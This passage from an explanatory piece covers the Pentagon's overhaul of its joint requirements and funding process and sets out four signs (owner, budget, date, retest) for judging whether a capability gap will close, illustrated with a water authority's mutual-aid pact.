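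The replacement links the ranking of problems to their funding. Under the order from the Office of the Secretary of War, the requirements council ranks the most important operational problems each year. A new board, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, recommends money for them from a reserve the Pentagon holds back from its overall budget. Unless the deputy secretary directs otherwise, the board's joint decisions go straight into the budget. Bertuca (2026) reported in *Pentagon begins sweeping overhaul of joint requirements process* that the detailed version that took effect in January 2026 also gives the armed services more authority.

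The old process did have a purpose. A senior service official told Breaking Defense that it was an important check for rigour and let the joint force see what each service was building. Small drones, for example, might suit the Army's own plans but be of little use to commanders in the Pacific, who have to cover vast distances. "Are we moving faster in the right direction?" the official asked. Some gaps also belong to no single service. The Joint Chiefs of Staff mention telling friend from foe in combat, a problem that all the services shared but none was responsible for solving.

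The biometrics study shows that JCIDS could produce money when someone personally linked its work to the budget process. The Pentagon's budget analysts were too busy to join the team, so its leader briefed them every week, usually over lunch, and the team timed its work to have a paper ready for the coming budget review. The requirements council recommended funding all three increments within about a month of the start. The new board should reduce the need for such improvisation. But the reserve will go mainly to the top-ranked problems, and there is no obvious way to use it for a cheap remedy to a low-ranked one. The reserve was due to start with the 2027 budget, so it is too early to know how well the board chooses.

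### Signs that a gap will close

An outsider who knows little about pumps or pandemics can judge a gap analysis by checking whether it gives four things for each gap. The last column shows how the water authority might fill them in for its mutual-aid pact.

| Sign | What to ask | The authority's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Which named person has to close the gap, and do they have the power to? | The director of operations, who can sign the pact |
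| Budget | Is the money in an approved budget? | Legal fees and two joint drills a year, from the training budget |
| Date | When will the new capacity work? | Six months after the board's decision |
| Retest | Who will repeat the original test, and when? | An outside auditor, who will call out all the crews one night in the seventh month |

The owner, budget, deadline and retest listed for each gap are all easy to fake. A committee is a poor owner because none of its members loses anything if the gap stays open. FEMA has twice found that requesting money does not guarantee getting it, so a request should not be listed as a budget. A deadline for finishing a plan doesn't establish when the plan will work. A retest held on a summer afternoon with a week's notice would make everyone look better prepared than they are.

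Publishing exercise reports and action plans makes it harder to fake progress on closing gaps. The COVID-19 Inquiry recommended that, unless national security prevents it, British governments publish a report within three months of every emergency exercise and, within six months, an action plan naming who will take each step. A utility could keep the details of its weak points secret and still publish who is responsible for closing each gap, the deadline, and the number of customers without cover.

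The retest matters most, because it can show that the other three entries were wrong. If only 78 people are running pumps when the auditor stops the clock, the authority can cover 13 of its 15 large sites. The pact will then have closed two-thirds of the gap between 54 and 90 people, and the director of operations will have to find 12 more.
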